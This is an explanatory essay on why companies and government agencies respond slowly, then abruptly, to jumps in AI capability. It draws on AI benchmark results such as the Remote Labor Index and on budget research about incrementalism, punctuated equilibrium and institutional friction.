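# Why organizations underreact to sudden jumps in AI capability

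## What is a sudden jump in AI capability, and what would a proportionate response to it be?

Companies and government agencies settle most of their spending once a year, usually starting from what they spent the year before. But an AI system may become able to do something new in any month, and an organization that hears of it has to decide whether to change its budget, staffing or rules. Often its staff discuss the news at length and change very little, then move a great deal of money at once, sometimes much later. Political scientists have described the same pattern in public budgets for decades. No study yet measures, across many organizations, how spending follows news of AI capability, so applying their research to AI is partly inference.

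A capability jump is a large, rapid change in what the public knows AI systems can do. News of a jump becomes a signal when it reaches an organization and gives it a reason to change what it spends or does. The response is the change in spending, staff or rules that follows, and talk about the news does not count. An underreaction is a response smaller or later than the signal justified.

### Two measured jumps

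*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures AI progress in paid jobs, a unit that an employer would recognize. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave the same briefs and files to AI agents, which are AI models that can operate a computer and carry out many steps on their own. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which human evaluators judged the agent's work at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

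In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3%, or about 99 projects, in *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its newest model.

The models improved over that time, and so did the way researchers ran them. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety tested three newer models partway through that period. It gave them up to 24 hours for each project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that reviewed the first one's work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. It capped the cost at $50 a project for most models and $150 for Claude Fable 5, a pricier predecessor of Fable 5.2. On a median job, Fable 5 could use up three quarters of the freelancer's fee and still fail. The gain came partly from this set-up, but it still matters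 in practice because a buyer can assemble a similar one.

Other researchers track the length of the tasks that AI can finish, measured by how long human experts need for them. An AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known version, for software work, and the British government's AI Security Institute has one for cybersecurity. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute says that in November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could finish was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the older rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the newer one by about 5.9. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and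 the institute could not tell whether they marked a new, faster one. The February estimate assumes 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A model with a higher limit might finish longer tasks.

How big a jump looks depends on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's time-horizon measure with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety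 found that agents did about as well on long projects as on short ones. They finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music.

How large a jump looks also depends on the test. In Anthropic's table, the Remote Labor Index score rose from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3% for Fable 5.2, while the score on a test of everyday computer use rose from 83.5% to 89.3%. A manager who followed only the second test would have seen ordinary progress.

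### How steady progress arrives as sudden news

A capability can grow smoothly and still produce a jump in a score, because many tests count only finished work. If a project has ten independent steps and a mistake in any one of them spoils it, an agent that gets each step right 69% of the time completes 0.69^10, or about 2.4%, of its projects. At 92% per step, it completes about 43%. A one-third increase in reliability per step has raised the amount of finished work almost eighteenfold. Someone who watched only finished projects would see almost no progress for a long time, then a large increase. This is only an illustration, since the Remote Labor Index does not record steps, but the two results happen to be close to the index's first and latest scores.

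Sometimes an AI system passes a test that people took for a lasting barrier. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) gives examples. In 2016 the best entrants in a contest on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, barely beat chance. By 2019 AI systems had reached the 90% that the contest required, although researchers worried that they did it by exploiting quirks in the data. Human benchmarks can also be imprecise. In a well-known contest for recognizing objects in photographs, the human standard came from two people with error rates of 5.1% and 12%, so a system with an 8% error rate would have beaten only one of them. Karnofsky still thinks the progress is real, since practical and commercial use of AI grew quickly over the same years.

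Testers and companies also decide when the public learns of a capability. The best published score on the index was 4.17% until the Center for AI Safety released scores of 6.3%, 8.3% and 15.8% for the three newer models on the same day. The top published score nearly quadrupled overnight, but the two lower scores would have shown a more gradual climb had they come out earlier. Release decisions have a similar effect. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it described the model as one of its Mythos class that it had made safe for general use. The first Mythos model had appeared in April 2026, so the capability was older than the public's access to it. Anthropic later suspended that access and then restored it.

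Outsiders may also be judging AI capability from partial evidence. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic publishes less about its internal use of AI than OpenAI does, and that Anthropic made METR redact the strongest evidence from a report on how much Anthropic's models speed up AI research.

A real jump in AI capability may still have little bearing on a particular organization's work. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents finished an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But success varied widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed at three quarters of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.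 An employer whose work resembles the checks has a much stronger reason to act than one whose work resembles the coding.

Models that lead benchmarks can also fall short on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, including the two that top Epoch's capability index. At 80% reliability, the time horizons that Naam extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation converts scores on Epoch's index into METR's time horizons, a step that some of Naam's critics dispute. The exact multiples therefore deserve little trust, but their direction agrees with Hong's tests.

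Automated measurement adds its own error. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human evaluators on older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, where human evaluators found 6.25%, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, where they found 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. An organization that had only the automated scores would have known which model was better, but would have thought both were two to three times as capable as they were.

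### The budget year

Suppose the signal is sound and relevant. How soon money can follow depends first on the calendar.

Work on a U.S. federal budget starts about 18 months before the budget year begins on October 1. In the spring, an agency's program offices propose their figures, usually starting from the budget base, which is last year's allocation. Over the summer, the agency's leadership ranks and trims the proposals, and in September it sends a request to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews agency spending. That office usually replies in late November, and the agency may appeal. Around February, the president sends Congress a combined budget, and committees there write the spending bills. The bills seldom become law by the October 1 deadline, so Congress passes a stopgap that holds agencies near last year's level and generally forbids new programs.

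An agency that learned of the 41.3% score in November 2026 had already started its 2027 budget year in October and, on the ordinary calendar, had submitted its 2028 request in September. The first request that could take the score into account from the start is the one for 2029. That money arrives in October 2028 at the earliest, 23 months after the news, and hiring people or signing a contract takes some months more.

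Agencies have faster ways to get money. Managers can reprogram it, which means moving it between purposes within one appropriation, though for larger sums they generally notify congressional committees first. Moving money between appropriations requires specific legal authority. Congress can also pass a supplemental appropriation mid-year, which it does mostly for wars, disasters and other emergencies. An agency can also press for a late change while the White House is still reviewing its request. For a modest sum, reprogramming is the most likely route, and it takes the money from something else the agency had planned to do.

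A company with a calendar-year budget has a shorter cycle. Executives set targets in the summer. Department heads propose spending and headcount in September and October, again working from last year's figures. The finance team and the chief executive then cut the total, and the board approves it in December. During the year, a department head can usually move money within the department's total, say from one software supplier to another, and can pay for a small trial within weeks. A large purchase or a new team needs the consent of the finance chief, who typically revisits the forecast every quarter. A company that heard the news in November 2026 had nearly settled its 2027 budget. Unless someone made an exception, the first budget it could build around the news takes effect in January 2028, fourteen months later. Companies vary, and a small start-up may have no such calendar.

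### Attention, statements, money and staff

In the meantime, an organization can react in ways that need no budget. The easiest is attention, as when executives read about the new model and the board puts it on the agenda. Statements come next, in speeches, strategy papers and press releases. Money has moved only when a budget or spending records change. Staffing has changed when the organization hires, retrains, reassigns or dismisses people, which tends to be slowest because someone has to define the jobs and fill them. Money can also move without staffing, as when a company buys AI licenses and nobody's job changes. Rules belong with money and staffing because a ban on AI tools, or a duty to test them, changes what people do even when the budget stays the same.

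Within six weeks of a capability jump, a hypothetical agency with a $400 million budget has published an AI strategy, its director has testified about AI, and a dozen officials meet every month on top of their normal duties. The agency has also moved $400,000 to AI work, a tenth of one percent of its budget. A researcher would find a strong reaction by counting speeches and documents but almost none by counting dollars.

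Reports about companies often blur the line between announcing a response and making one. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, 2026), an article on METR's chart, reports that chief executives had made "radical shifts in strategy" because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The chart covers programming and AI research and does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. A company that announces such a shift but keeps the same payroll and budget has only made a statement, whereas one that freezes hiring has responded, perhaps too strongly.

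### What would count as proportionate

A proportionate response is as large and as early as the signal justifies, given how reliable the signal is and how harmful delay would be. An overreaction is larger or earlier than that, and an underreaction is smaller or later. So a small response isn't necessarily an underreaction. An office whose work resembles the projects that AI agents still fail at may do best to spend nothing for now, and waiting can be reasonable even when the news is true and relevant.

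Nobody can observe the proportionate response directly, because it depends partly on how likely the harm is. Suppose an agency would lose $50 million if attackers used a new AI capability against it while it was unprepared, and preparation would prevent the whole loss. If the chance of such an attack this year is 20%, preparation is worth up to $10 million. If the chance is 2%, it is worth up to $1 million. An agency that spends $3 million has underreacted in the first case and overreacted in the second, but its accounts wouldn't show which case it was in.

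Hindsight is of limited help in judging whether a response was proportionate. A year without an attack is the more likely outcome at either probability, so it cannot show which estimate was right. The agency's decision should be judged by what it had reason to believe at the time, but few organizations write down the probability they had in mind, the loss they feared or the options they rejected. Spending records are also hard to interpret, since a cloud contract or a training course may or may not be a response to AI news. Scholars of public budgets also have no standard for judging any single decision, so they look for underreaction in the pattern of changes across many budget lines and many years.

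## What do budget records show about how governments change their spending?

From the late 1950s, most scholars of public budgets expected spending to change gradually. Charles Lindblom argued in "The Science of Muddling Through" (1959) that administrators seldom rethink a policy from scratch and mostly adjust what they already do. Aaron Wildavsky applied the idea to budgets in 1964. According to the resulting theory, incrementalism, officials start from existing spending, called the budget base, and give each agency a "fair share" of any new money, meaning roughly the same percentage increase as the others. Similarly, an agency with 20 programs and a 4% increase would give each program about 4% more.

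The incrementalists had good reasons to expect small changes in spending, which Jones and Baumgartner set out in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy* (2005) before arguing against the theory. Officials can easily reverse a small mistake, and they want to know roughly what next year will bring. American institutions also overlap and can block one another, so the people who run them tend to settle on something close to what they already have.

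For years, critics and defenders of the theory argued about how large a budget change had to be to count against it. They could not settle the question because a 10% change seemed trivial to some and drastic to others. In 1980 and 1981, John Padgett avoided the problem by asking what the whole distribution of yearly changes should look like if officials budgeted as the theory described.

### Why small steps imply a bell curve

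Write P_t for a program's allocation in year t. In its simplest form, incrementalism is

P_t = P_{t−1} + e_t

where e_t is this year's adjustment. Many separate pressures go into that adjustment, such as a rise in prices, a new legal duty or a skeptical committee chair. According to the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent influences tends toward a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, as long as no single influence dominates and none varies without limit. The influences themselves can have almost any shape.

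Jones and Baumgartner tested how many influences must combine to produce a normal distribution. They drew 10,000 random values for each of five variables and distorted each variable with a different function, so that none was close to normally distributed. When they added the five variables together, statistical tests detected no difference between the sums and a normal distribution.

Budgets also tend to grow with the economy. If a program grows at a steady rate k, then P_t = (1 + k)P_{t−1} + e_t, and dividing by last year's allocation gives

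(P_t − P_{t−1}) / P_{t−1} = k + v_t

where v_t is the adjustment as a share of last year's allocation. Growth slides the bell curve to the right and leaves its shape alone. An incrementalist should therefore expect a chart of yearly percentage changes, taken from many programs over many years, to form a bell centered on the usual growth rate.

Padgett also modeled a different habit, in which officials who must save money consider larger and larger cuts, starting with a small one, and stop at the first that meets their target. Their choices would form a distribution with a slender peak and long tails on both sides.

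### American budgets since 1947

Jones and Baumgartner ran the test on U.S. budget authority, the legal permission that Congress gives agencies to commit money, from 1947 to 2003. The Office of Management and Budget sorts this money into categories such as housing assistance. Jones and Baumgartner calculated each category's yearly percentage change after inflation and put all the changes into one chart, because no single category has enough years to show a distribution. The same data through 2000 contain 3,024 yearly changes.

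The typical program grew by about 4% a year, as an incrementalist would expect. But compared with a bell curve, the chart of annual changes had a tall, narrow center of very small changes, too few moderate changes, and too many extreme ones. For comparison, Jones and Baumgartner drew a normal curve with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. If such a curve is centered on 4%, a program more than doubles its money about twice in 3,000 cases and grows by more than 150% about once in two million. Real programs have grown far more than that, such as housing assistance, which went from $7.5 billion to $147 billion across 1974 and 1975.

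An extra $20 million triples a $10 million program but adds only 0.2% to a $10 billion one, so a chart of percentage changes could have fat tails merely because some programs are tiny. *How budgets change* (Segal and Baumgartner, 2024) follows the usual practice of leaving out changes from a very small base, in this case below $100 million in 2009 dollars. It also repeats the analysis using each category's share of the total budget and finds similar results. Small programs are therefore unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

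The usual measure of this shape is kurtosis. It is calculated by raising each change's distance from the average to the fourth power, averaging the results, and dividing by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives much more weight to the few changes far from the average. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

If a government has 100 programs, and in one year 98 of them grow or shrink by 3%, one grows by 60% and one shrinks by 60%, the standard deviation of the changes is 9 percentage points and the kurtosis is about 40. The kurtosis is high because most programs changed little and two changed a lot. It reflects how the changes are distributed rather than their overall size. If the program that shrank by 60% had shrunk by 3% instead, spending would have changed less overall, but the kurtosis would have risen above 60 because the one remaining extreme would stand out more.

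Because of this sensitivity, many researchers now prefer L-kurtosis, a related measure that depends less on single extreme cases. Its maximum is 1, and its value for a normal distribution is 0.123. Others want to replace both measures. In *Why We Should Use the Gini Coefficient to Assess Punctuated Equilibrium Theory* (2022), Kaplaner and Steinebach propose the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, because it shows directly how far a few cases account for most of the change. Workman and Thomas (2024) list further candidates and ask whether the choice alters comparisons between governments. Still, of 67 papers on the subject since 2005, 49 used kurtosis or L-kurtosis, sometimes alongside other measures.

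Yearly budget changes are far from normally distributed on every measure. Other researchers have found the same shape in U.S. cities, British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and Texas school districts. This pattern fits punctuated equilibrium, a theory Baumgartner and Jones proposed in 1993, in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes in bursts.

### Attention and money

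Social Security, the American public pension, is an example of such a burst. Congress gave the program its basic form in 1939, and a year later it covered only 6% of the elderly. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged Congress to expand it. Advisory commissions recommended reform, committees held hearings, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Expansion would even have raised money for the government during the war, because workers would have paid in long before they retired. Yet Congress made only two minor adjustments in ten years. Then in 1950 it raised benefits by 77% and extended them to many more people. Inflation-adjusted spending grew 3% in the year before the reform, then 25% and 37% in the next two years.

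Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) tell this story in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, then compare different activities to see whether such gaps between attention and spending are general. If institutional friction holds back responses, activities that need many people's agreement should change less smoothly than those that need few people's.

The researchers gathered 15 data sets with 305,486 observations and ranked them from least to most friction before looking at the results. Stock markets came first, because a buyer and a seller need nobody else's consent. Elections, news coverage, and the steps of lawmaking followed, in that order. Budgets came last, because a large change needs the same agreement as a law and also has to overcome settled routines. The table below keeps this predicted order.

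| What changes | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Daily returns on the Dow Jones stock index | 7.6 |
| Votes for president, from one election to the next | 5.9 |
| Votes for the Senate | 4.5 |
| Votes for the House of Representatives | 3.7 |
| *New York Times* stories on each political topic | 10.2 |
| Senate hearings on each topic | 28.4 |
| House hearings on each topic | 29.3 |
| *Congressional Quarterly* stories on each topic | 23.5 |
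| Presidential executive orders on each topic | 9.8 |
| New laws on each topic | 23.8 |
| Total federal spending, 1800–1994 | 59.6 |
| Budget authority by category, 1947–2000 | 85.3 |

The broad ordering holds, with average scores of 72 for the two budget series, about 23 for the steps of lawmaking, and about 6 for elections, markets and news coverage. But executive orders score far lower than expected, new laws score lower than the hearings that come before them, and elections score lower than the stock market. The researchers also left out changes above 1,000%, since a few of those can dominate the calculation.

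Small counts may partly explain why the kurtosis ranking doesn't fully match the expected order. The data contain 3,659 executive orders across 1,045 combinations of topic and year, an average of three or four each. Going from two orders to four is a 100% increase, so large percentage changes are common in that series, which lowers its kurtosis. When the researchers instead estimated how far each distribution's tail stretches, executive orders fell between hearings and laws, as expected, and laws had the longest tail of any series except budgets. This supports the friction account, but it also means that the finer ranking depends on the measure used.

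This pattern also appears outside the United States. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig et al., 2009) compares several decades of government activity in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. In each country, friction grew as issues moved from the early to the final stages of policymaking.

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen acknowledge that friction is only one cause of this shape and that bandwagons also produce it. If a large increase for one program encourages supporters of other programs to demand the same, big changes will bunch together even where agreement is easy. The researchers could not separate the two causes in their data, and they thought such chain reactions were most evident in budgets, which had the highest scores.

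### Is there a general law of budgets?

In every series except budgets, the number of cases fell exponentially with the size of the change. A power function fit the budget data better. The difference matters most for very large changes. If 100 yearly increases exceed 20% and 50 of them exceed 40%, an exponential curve halves the number again with every further 20 points, so fewer than one increase exceeds 160%. A power curve halves the number only when the size doubles, so about 12 do. A government whose budget follows a power curve should plan for enormous changes as rare but recurring events.

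In *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009), Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues found the same curve in other countries, under both parliamentary and presidential systems and at national and lower levels of government. In most of the data sets, increases were more punctuated than cuts. They suggested that urgency spreads when governments expand, whereas cuts require more negotiation and concessions, which tends to limit extreme changes. Local budgets were less punctuated than national ones, as we would expect from friction if a town council needs fewer separate bodies to agree than a national government does.

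The evidence that budget changes follow a power function was weaker than the word "law" suggests. Researchers had mostly plotted the size of changes against their frequency on logarithmic scales and looked for a straight line. A power function gives a straight line on such a plot, but several other distributions with fat tails come close. For increases in U.S. budget authority, the power function explained 99.0% of the variation and the exponential 98.4%, so the two had been hard to tell apart from the start.

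*How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke 2019) applies a stricter procedure to data that Christian Breunig and Bryan Jones had used for one of these claims. The data are yearly changes in total, domestic and defense spending in the United States, 204 of each. Fatke first estimated where the tail begins, because power laws usually hold only beyond some threshold. That left between 48 and 69 changes in each series. Fatke then generated artificial data from a true power law, and these fit the law worse than the real data did in 25% to 62% of cases. The procedure rejects a power law when that share is 10% or below, so it did not reject one for any of the three series.

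Fatke compared the power law with three other distributions, including the exponential, and found no significant evidence in any series for one over another. Separate tests of increases and cuts gave similar results, though with even fewer cases. This is partly because extreme changes are rare by definition, and two centuries of American spending include only a few dozen. The results don't support incrementalism, since the comparison left out the bell curve that incrementalism predicts. But they do mean we can't be confident about how often the most extreme changes should occur, because the distributions differ most in that range.

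Even a well-established power law would not identify its cause, because many simple mechanisms generate power laws, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out in the notebook *Power Law Distributions, 1/f Noise, Long-Memory Time Series*. Supporting one mechanism requires finding something else that it implies and the others don't. The friction ranking is an attempt at this, because it predicts which institutions should be more punctuated, not just that all of them will be.

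### Could uneven events produce the same tails?

Jones and Baumgartner used the central limit theorem to argue that if officials weighed many sources of information sensibly and responded in proportion, their responses would be normally distributed. Because the responses are not, they concluded that officials must be responding out of proportion. On this view, wars and disasters may explain any one large change but cannot explain the shape of the overall distribution.

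In *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019), Bruce Desmarais showed that the usual assumptions yield normally distributed pressures only if the pressures have the same variance in every period. Suppose the pressures on a budget follow a bell curve every year, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in nine years out of ten and 50 in the tenth, a year of war or recession. If a government answered each pressure exactly in proportion, its budget changes would have a kurtosis of about 25. Its record would look punctuated even though it had never underreacted or overreacted. As a possible real example of such a pressure, Desmarais pointed to a major opinion-survey question on which the spread of answers changes over time.

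I think this objection is the most damaging of the statistical ones, because it concerns the step from the shape to the verdict.

The ranking of institutions by friction still has some support. News editors, committees and budget officials in Washington live through the same wars and recessions, so if uneven events were the only cause, the tails of their records should be about equally fat. Instead, the scores for tail fatness rise from 10 for newspaper stories to 85 for budget authority. The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper has a limited number of pages and a budget line has no such ceiling, but it is better evidence of friction than the shape of any one series.

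A chart that pools a steady pension program with a disaster-relief fund will also have fat tails, even if each program's changes follow a bell curve of their own. Derek Epp and Baumgartner reported in 2017 that a budget category's instability depends on the capacity of the institutions involved, on whether slow demographic trends drive the spending, and on outside crises. Mixing calm and volatile categories therefore probably explains some of the fat tails in the pooled American chart. But it can't explain all of them, because single categories such as housing assistance also have long quiet stretches and enormous jumps.

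### Trends and reversals

A chart of yearly changes also leaves out their order, so it can't show when small changes in the same direction add up to a large one. Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, grew from $19 billion in 1967 to almost half a trillion dollars in 2014, after inflation. That is about 7% a year, and few of those years would stand out on a chart. Lindblom himself argued in 1979 that a quick series of small steps can change more than a rare large one. Some critics go further and argue that steady change is what a good government response looks like. Benjamin Cashore and Michael Howlett, for example, described how forest policy in the Pacific Northwest tightened step by step as demands to protect endangered species grew.

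Segal and Baumgartner tested this idea on 60 categories of U.S. spending from 1947 to 2014. They counted a run of changes as a trend if it kept the same direction for at least four years, ignoring a single year's reversal if the next year more than made up for it. Almost 65% of the 3,699 yearly changes belonged to such trends. Changes within trends were no closer to a bell curve than changes outside them, as they should have been if trends reflected smooth adjustment. L-kurtosis was 0.584 inside trends and 0.574 outside them, and it was no lower in longer trends than in shorter ones. It was higher, about 0.7, when each trend was measured from start to finish instead of year by year.

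Growth was also highly concentrated. Of the 202 upward trends, 21% accounted for 80% of the accumulated percentage growth, and six accounted for half. The largest was housing assistance, which grew from about $326 million in 1954 to almost $150 billion in 1975. All six combined years of steady growth with at least one very large jump. Cuts were spread more evenly, with 55% of the downward trends accounting for 80% of the decline. This agrees with the earlier finding that governments increase spending more abruptly than they cut it, although percentage growth has no upper limit and a cut cannot exceed 100%.

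Segal and Baumgartner conclude that officials can respond out of proportion even while a budget moves in the right direction for years. Their results show that spending can keep moving in one direction by uneven amounts. It is harder to say whether those changes were out of proportion, because uneven events could explain them, just as they could explain changes outside a trend. Nobody measured the need for housing assistance each year and compared it with spending.

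Large changes can also cancel out. Carla Flink and Scott Robinson studied more than 1,000 Texas school districts over nearly 20 years and found that many punctuations were immediately followed by an adjustment in the opposite direction. School boards may overshoot and then correct themselves, or some of the spending may have been meant to happen only once. For example, a district that spends $100 million a year might add $30 million for a new building. Its records would show a 30% increase and then a 23% cut when the building is finished, which count as two punctuations even though the board planned both in one decision.

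Robinson and other colleagues found in 2014 that a district or program that has just had a punctuation, meaning a large and sudden budget change, is more likely to have another. Reversals would account for some of these repeats. Breunig and Chris Koski found that the more punctuated parts of American state budgets grew less over the long run. A sudden, large increase is therefore a poor guide to a program's funding ten years later.

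### What the shape leaves out

Kurtosis is calculated only from the sizes of budget changes, so it doesn't show whether those changes matched needs. In the earlier example of a government with 100 programs, where one gained 60% and one lost 60%, the increase might have gone to a program facing an emergency. The kurtosis would be the same if that program had gained only 3% and the 60% increase had gone to a program that had no use for it.

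The chart also doesn't show timing. An increase that came a month after the first warning looks the same on it as one of the same size that came ten years after. Two programs that each grew by 2% also look the same, even if the managers of one studied a new development and found that it didn't concern them, while the managers of the other never heard of it. One program may have responded proportionately while the other underreacted.

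Researchers can't tell from a single budget line whether a change is a punctuation, meaning an unusually large change, because they identify punctuations by comparison with at least several hundred other changes. A 40% increase that would be extraordinary for a pension program may be routine for disaster relief. An agency that first set aside money for AI in 2023 had made only three yearly changes to that line by 2026, which is too few for this comparison.

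## Why does most news fail to move money until a lot moves at once?

Budget records show that spending moves in bursts, but not what happens between the arrival of news and a change in spending. In 2005 Jones and Baumgartner proposed a model of that step. They thought that governments have plenty of information, whereas many earlier theories had treated it as scarce and hard to find. Interest groups, think tanks and agencies are eager to supply it because a rival will if they don't, and Congress has created agencies mainly to write reports. Officials are instead short of attention, as the economist Herbert Simon argued, so they struggle to decide which messages matter and how much.

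### Weighing many indicators

Suppose an official follows several indicators of a problem, I₁ to Iₙ, and gives each a weight w for its relevance and reliability. The weighted sum is an index of how serious the problem is:

L = w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + … + wₙIₙ

The official then changes spending by kL, plus some random error, where k converts points on the index into dollars. Officials rarely write this sum down, but they often do something like it. According to the political scientist Douglas Arnold, legislators guess what voters will care about at the next election by reading their mail, talking to constituents, watching how issues develop and learning from colleagues' mistakes, then combining these clues into one estimate.

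Someone who weighs the indicators well changes spending in proportion to how much the indicators change overall. If there are many indicators and their weights are not too unequal, the spending changes form a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner tested this with five variables that had oddly shaped distributions, and equal weights gave a kurtosis of 2.94, close to the normal curve's 3.

### Indicator lock

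They then repeated the exercise with a weight of 0.8 on one variable and 0.05 on each of the other four, and the kurtosis rose to 5.65. The uneven weights represent what they call indicator lock, in which people facing a complicated situation fix on one aspect and neglect the rest, often with the help of a slogan such as "health care is a right".

An agency's security office might combine five indicators, each scored out of 100, into a weighted index: attacks on its systems last year, audit findings, staff vacancies, software prices, and AI capability. If each indicator has a weight of 0.2, a 10-point rise in AI capability raises the index by 2 points. If the office instead puts 0.8 on last year's attacks and 0.05 on each of the others, the same rise adds half a point, while a 10-point rise in attacks adds 8. With those weights, the office will hardly react to AI until AI has caused attacks.

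The neglected indicators keep changing, and the gap grows between what the office does and what it would do if it tracked them all. Eventually something forces the office to look, and it has to catch up all at once. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. Officials had plenty of information about problems there but treated it as irrelevant to policy until newspapers and broadcasters published photographs. The subject then became urgent within days.

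Jones and Baumgartner attribute the fat tails in this simulation entirely to the unequal weights, which is too strong. If a decision maker follows one indicator, the responses have roughly the same distribution as that indicator. The heavily weighted variable in the simulation was far from normal. Jones and Baumgartner concede that if it had been normal, the responses would have been close to normal too, though they regard that as luck. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2006) give a real example in *Are Political Systems Poised between the Order of Friction and the Chaos of Urgency?* Quarterly growth of the American economy between 1947 and 2005 was roughly normally distributed, so a government that tied its spending to growth alone would have had no punctuations, even though it ignored everything else.

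Indicator lock can therefore make spending either less or more volatile than the conditions it responds to. Spending is likely to be more volatile than those conditions at a firm that judges AI only by a test of finished projects.

### Four costs of responding

Even an official who weighs the evidence perfectly has to get an organization to act on it. Jones and Baumgartner distinguish four costs of doing so. An agency that might buy an AI tool to search its software for weaknesses would face these costs.

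Cognitive costs arise when people don't know there is a decision to make, for example because nobody at the agency follows AI testing. Once somebody raises the question, information costs begin, because the agency has to find out whether the tool works on its own systems, perhaps through a three-month trial. Decision costs come from reaching agreement among the people who can refuse, such as the budget office, the lawyers and a congressional committee. Transaction costs come after agreement, when the agency has to sign a contract and check that the supplier keeps to it.

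Jones and Baumgartner merge the last two into one category because, in government, reaching an agreement is usually harder than carrying it out. They expect cognitive and information costs in every institution, because all institutions are staffed by people. Decision costs depend much more on the rules. An agency head who needs a new appropriation to buy the tool faces far more of them than one who can buy it on their own authority.

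How these costs affect spending depends on how they vary with the strength of the signal. With no costs, the response is R = bS, where S is the signal and b is the response per unit of signal. With a fixed cost C, it becomes R = bS − C, or zero if bS is less than C. If b is 1 and C is 2, a signal of 1 gets no response, a signal of 3 gets a response of 1, and a signal of 5 gets a response of 3. The organization ignores signals below the cutoff of 2, but above it each extra unit of signal adds one unit of response.

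Jones and Baumgartner think that neither equation fits politics, because costs there depend on what people choose to do. Opponents can use the rules to block a change, but when the signal is strong some of them join the bandwagon and push for more than it justifies. The costs therefore shrink as the signal grows. The argument has a weak point, which is that opponents may not bother to fight a small change, and that would make small responses cheap. But for the simulation they assumed that weak signals meet the most resistance, and used a cube:

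R = bS³

When b is 1, a signal of 0.5 now produces a response of 0.125, a signal of 1 produces 1, and a signal of 2 produces 8. The organization almost ignores weak news and overreacts to strong news.

One simulation drew 10,000 signals from a normal distribution and cubed them to represent cognitive costs, which raised the kurtosis from 3.0 to 36.3. Cubing the results again to represent institutional costs raised it to 977. The same two steps raised the kurtosis of evenly spread signals, which have no extremes, from 1.8 to 3.7 and then to 9.7. Each added layer of friction made the responses more punctuated, with many small changes and a few very large ones. This agrees with the ranking of American institutions, from elections as the least punctuated to budgets as the most.

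The sizes of these numbers matter much less than their ranking. The exact kurtosis of a cubed normal variable is 46.2, and that of one cubed twice is about 187,000. A sample of 10,000 cannot show a kurtosis much above 10,000, so the 977 depends on how many signals the researchers drew and on the few largest among them. They also call the cube an arbitrary choice. When they represented cognitive costs with a square root instead, as if people reacted quickly and then lost interest, the kurtosis fell to 2.5, below that of a bell curve. Cubing those results for institutional costs raised it to 7.5. Human habits can thus push toward or away from punctuation, while the delay built into institutions pushes toward it.

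### How a backlog builds up

In the cubic model, the response depends only on the current signal, as if the organization had no memory. Jones and Baumgartner also built a version with James Stimson, a political scientist who wrote the code, in which unanswered signals accumulate.

In each period, the organization adds a new signal to its backlog, the unanswered part of past signals. If the total is above a threshold, the organization responds to all of it; otherwise, it responds to only a fraction and carries the rest forward. The threshold represents institutional friction, and the fraction represents what people can do without overcoming it, such as moving small sums within an existing budget.

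Suppose that a signal of 1 arrives every quarter, the threshold is 2.5, and the partial response is 20%.

| Quarter | New signal | Signal plus backlog | Response | Backlog carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.44 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.95 | 2.95 | 0 |

Over the year, the organization receives signals worth 4 and responds with a total of 4, but 74% of that response comes in the last quarter. An outsider looking for the event that set off this burst would find none, because the news in the fourth quarter was the same as in the other three.

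The example follows the article's description of the model. The printed formula differs slightly because, above the threshold, it multiplies only the current signal. Under that formula, no response could exceed 1, and the organization would never catch up.

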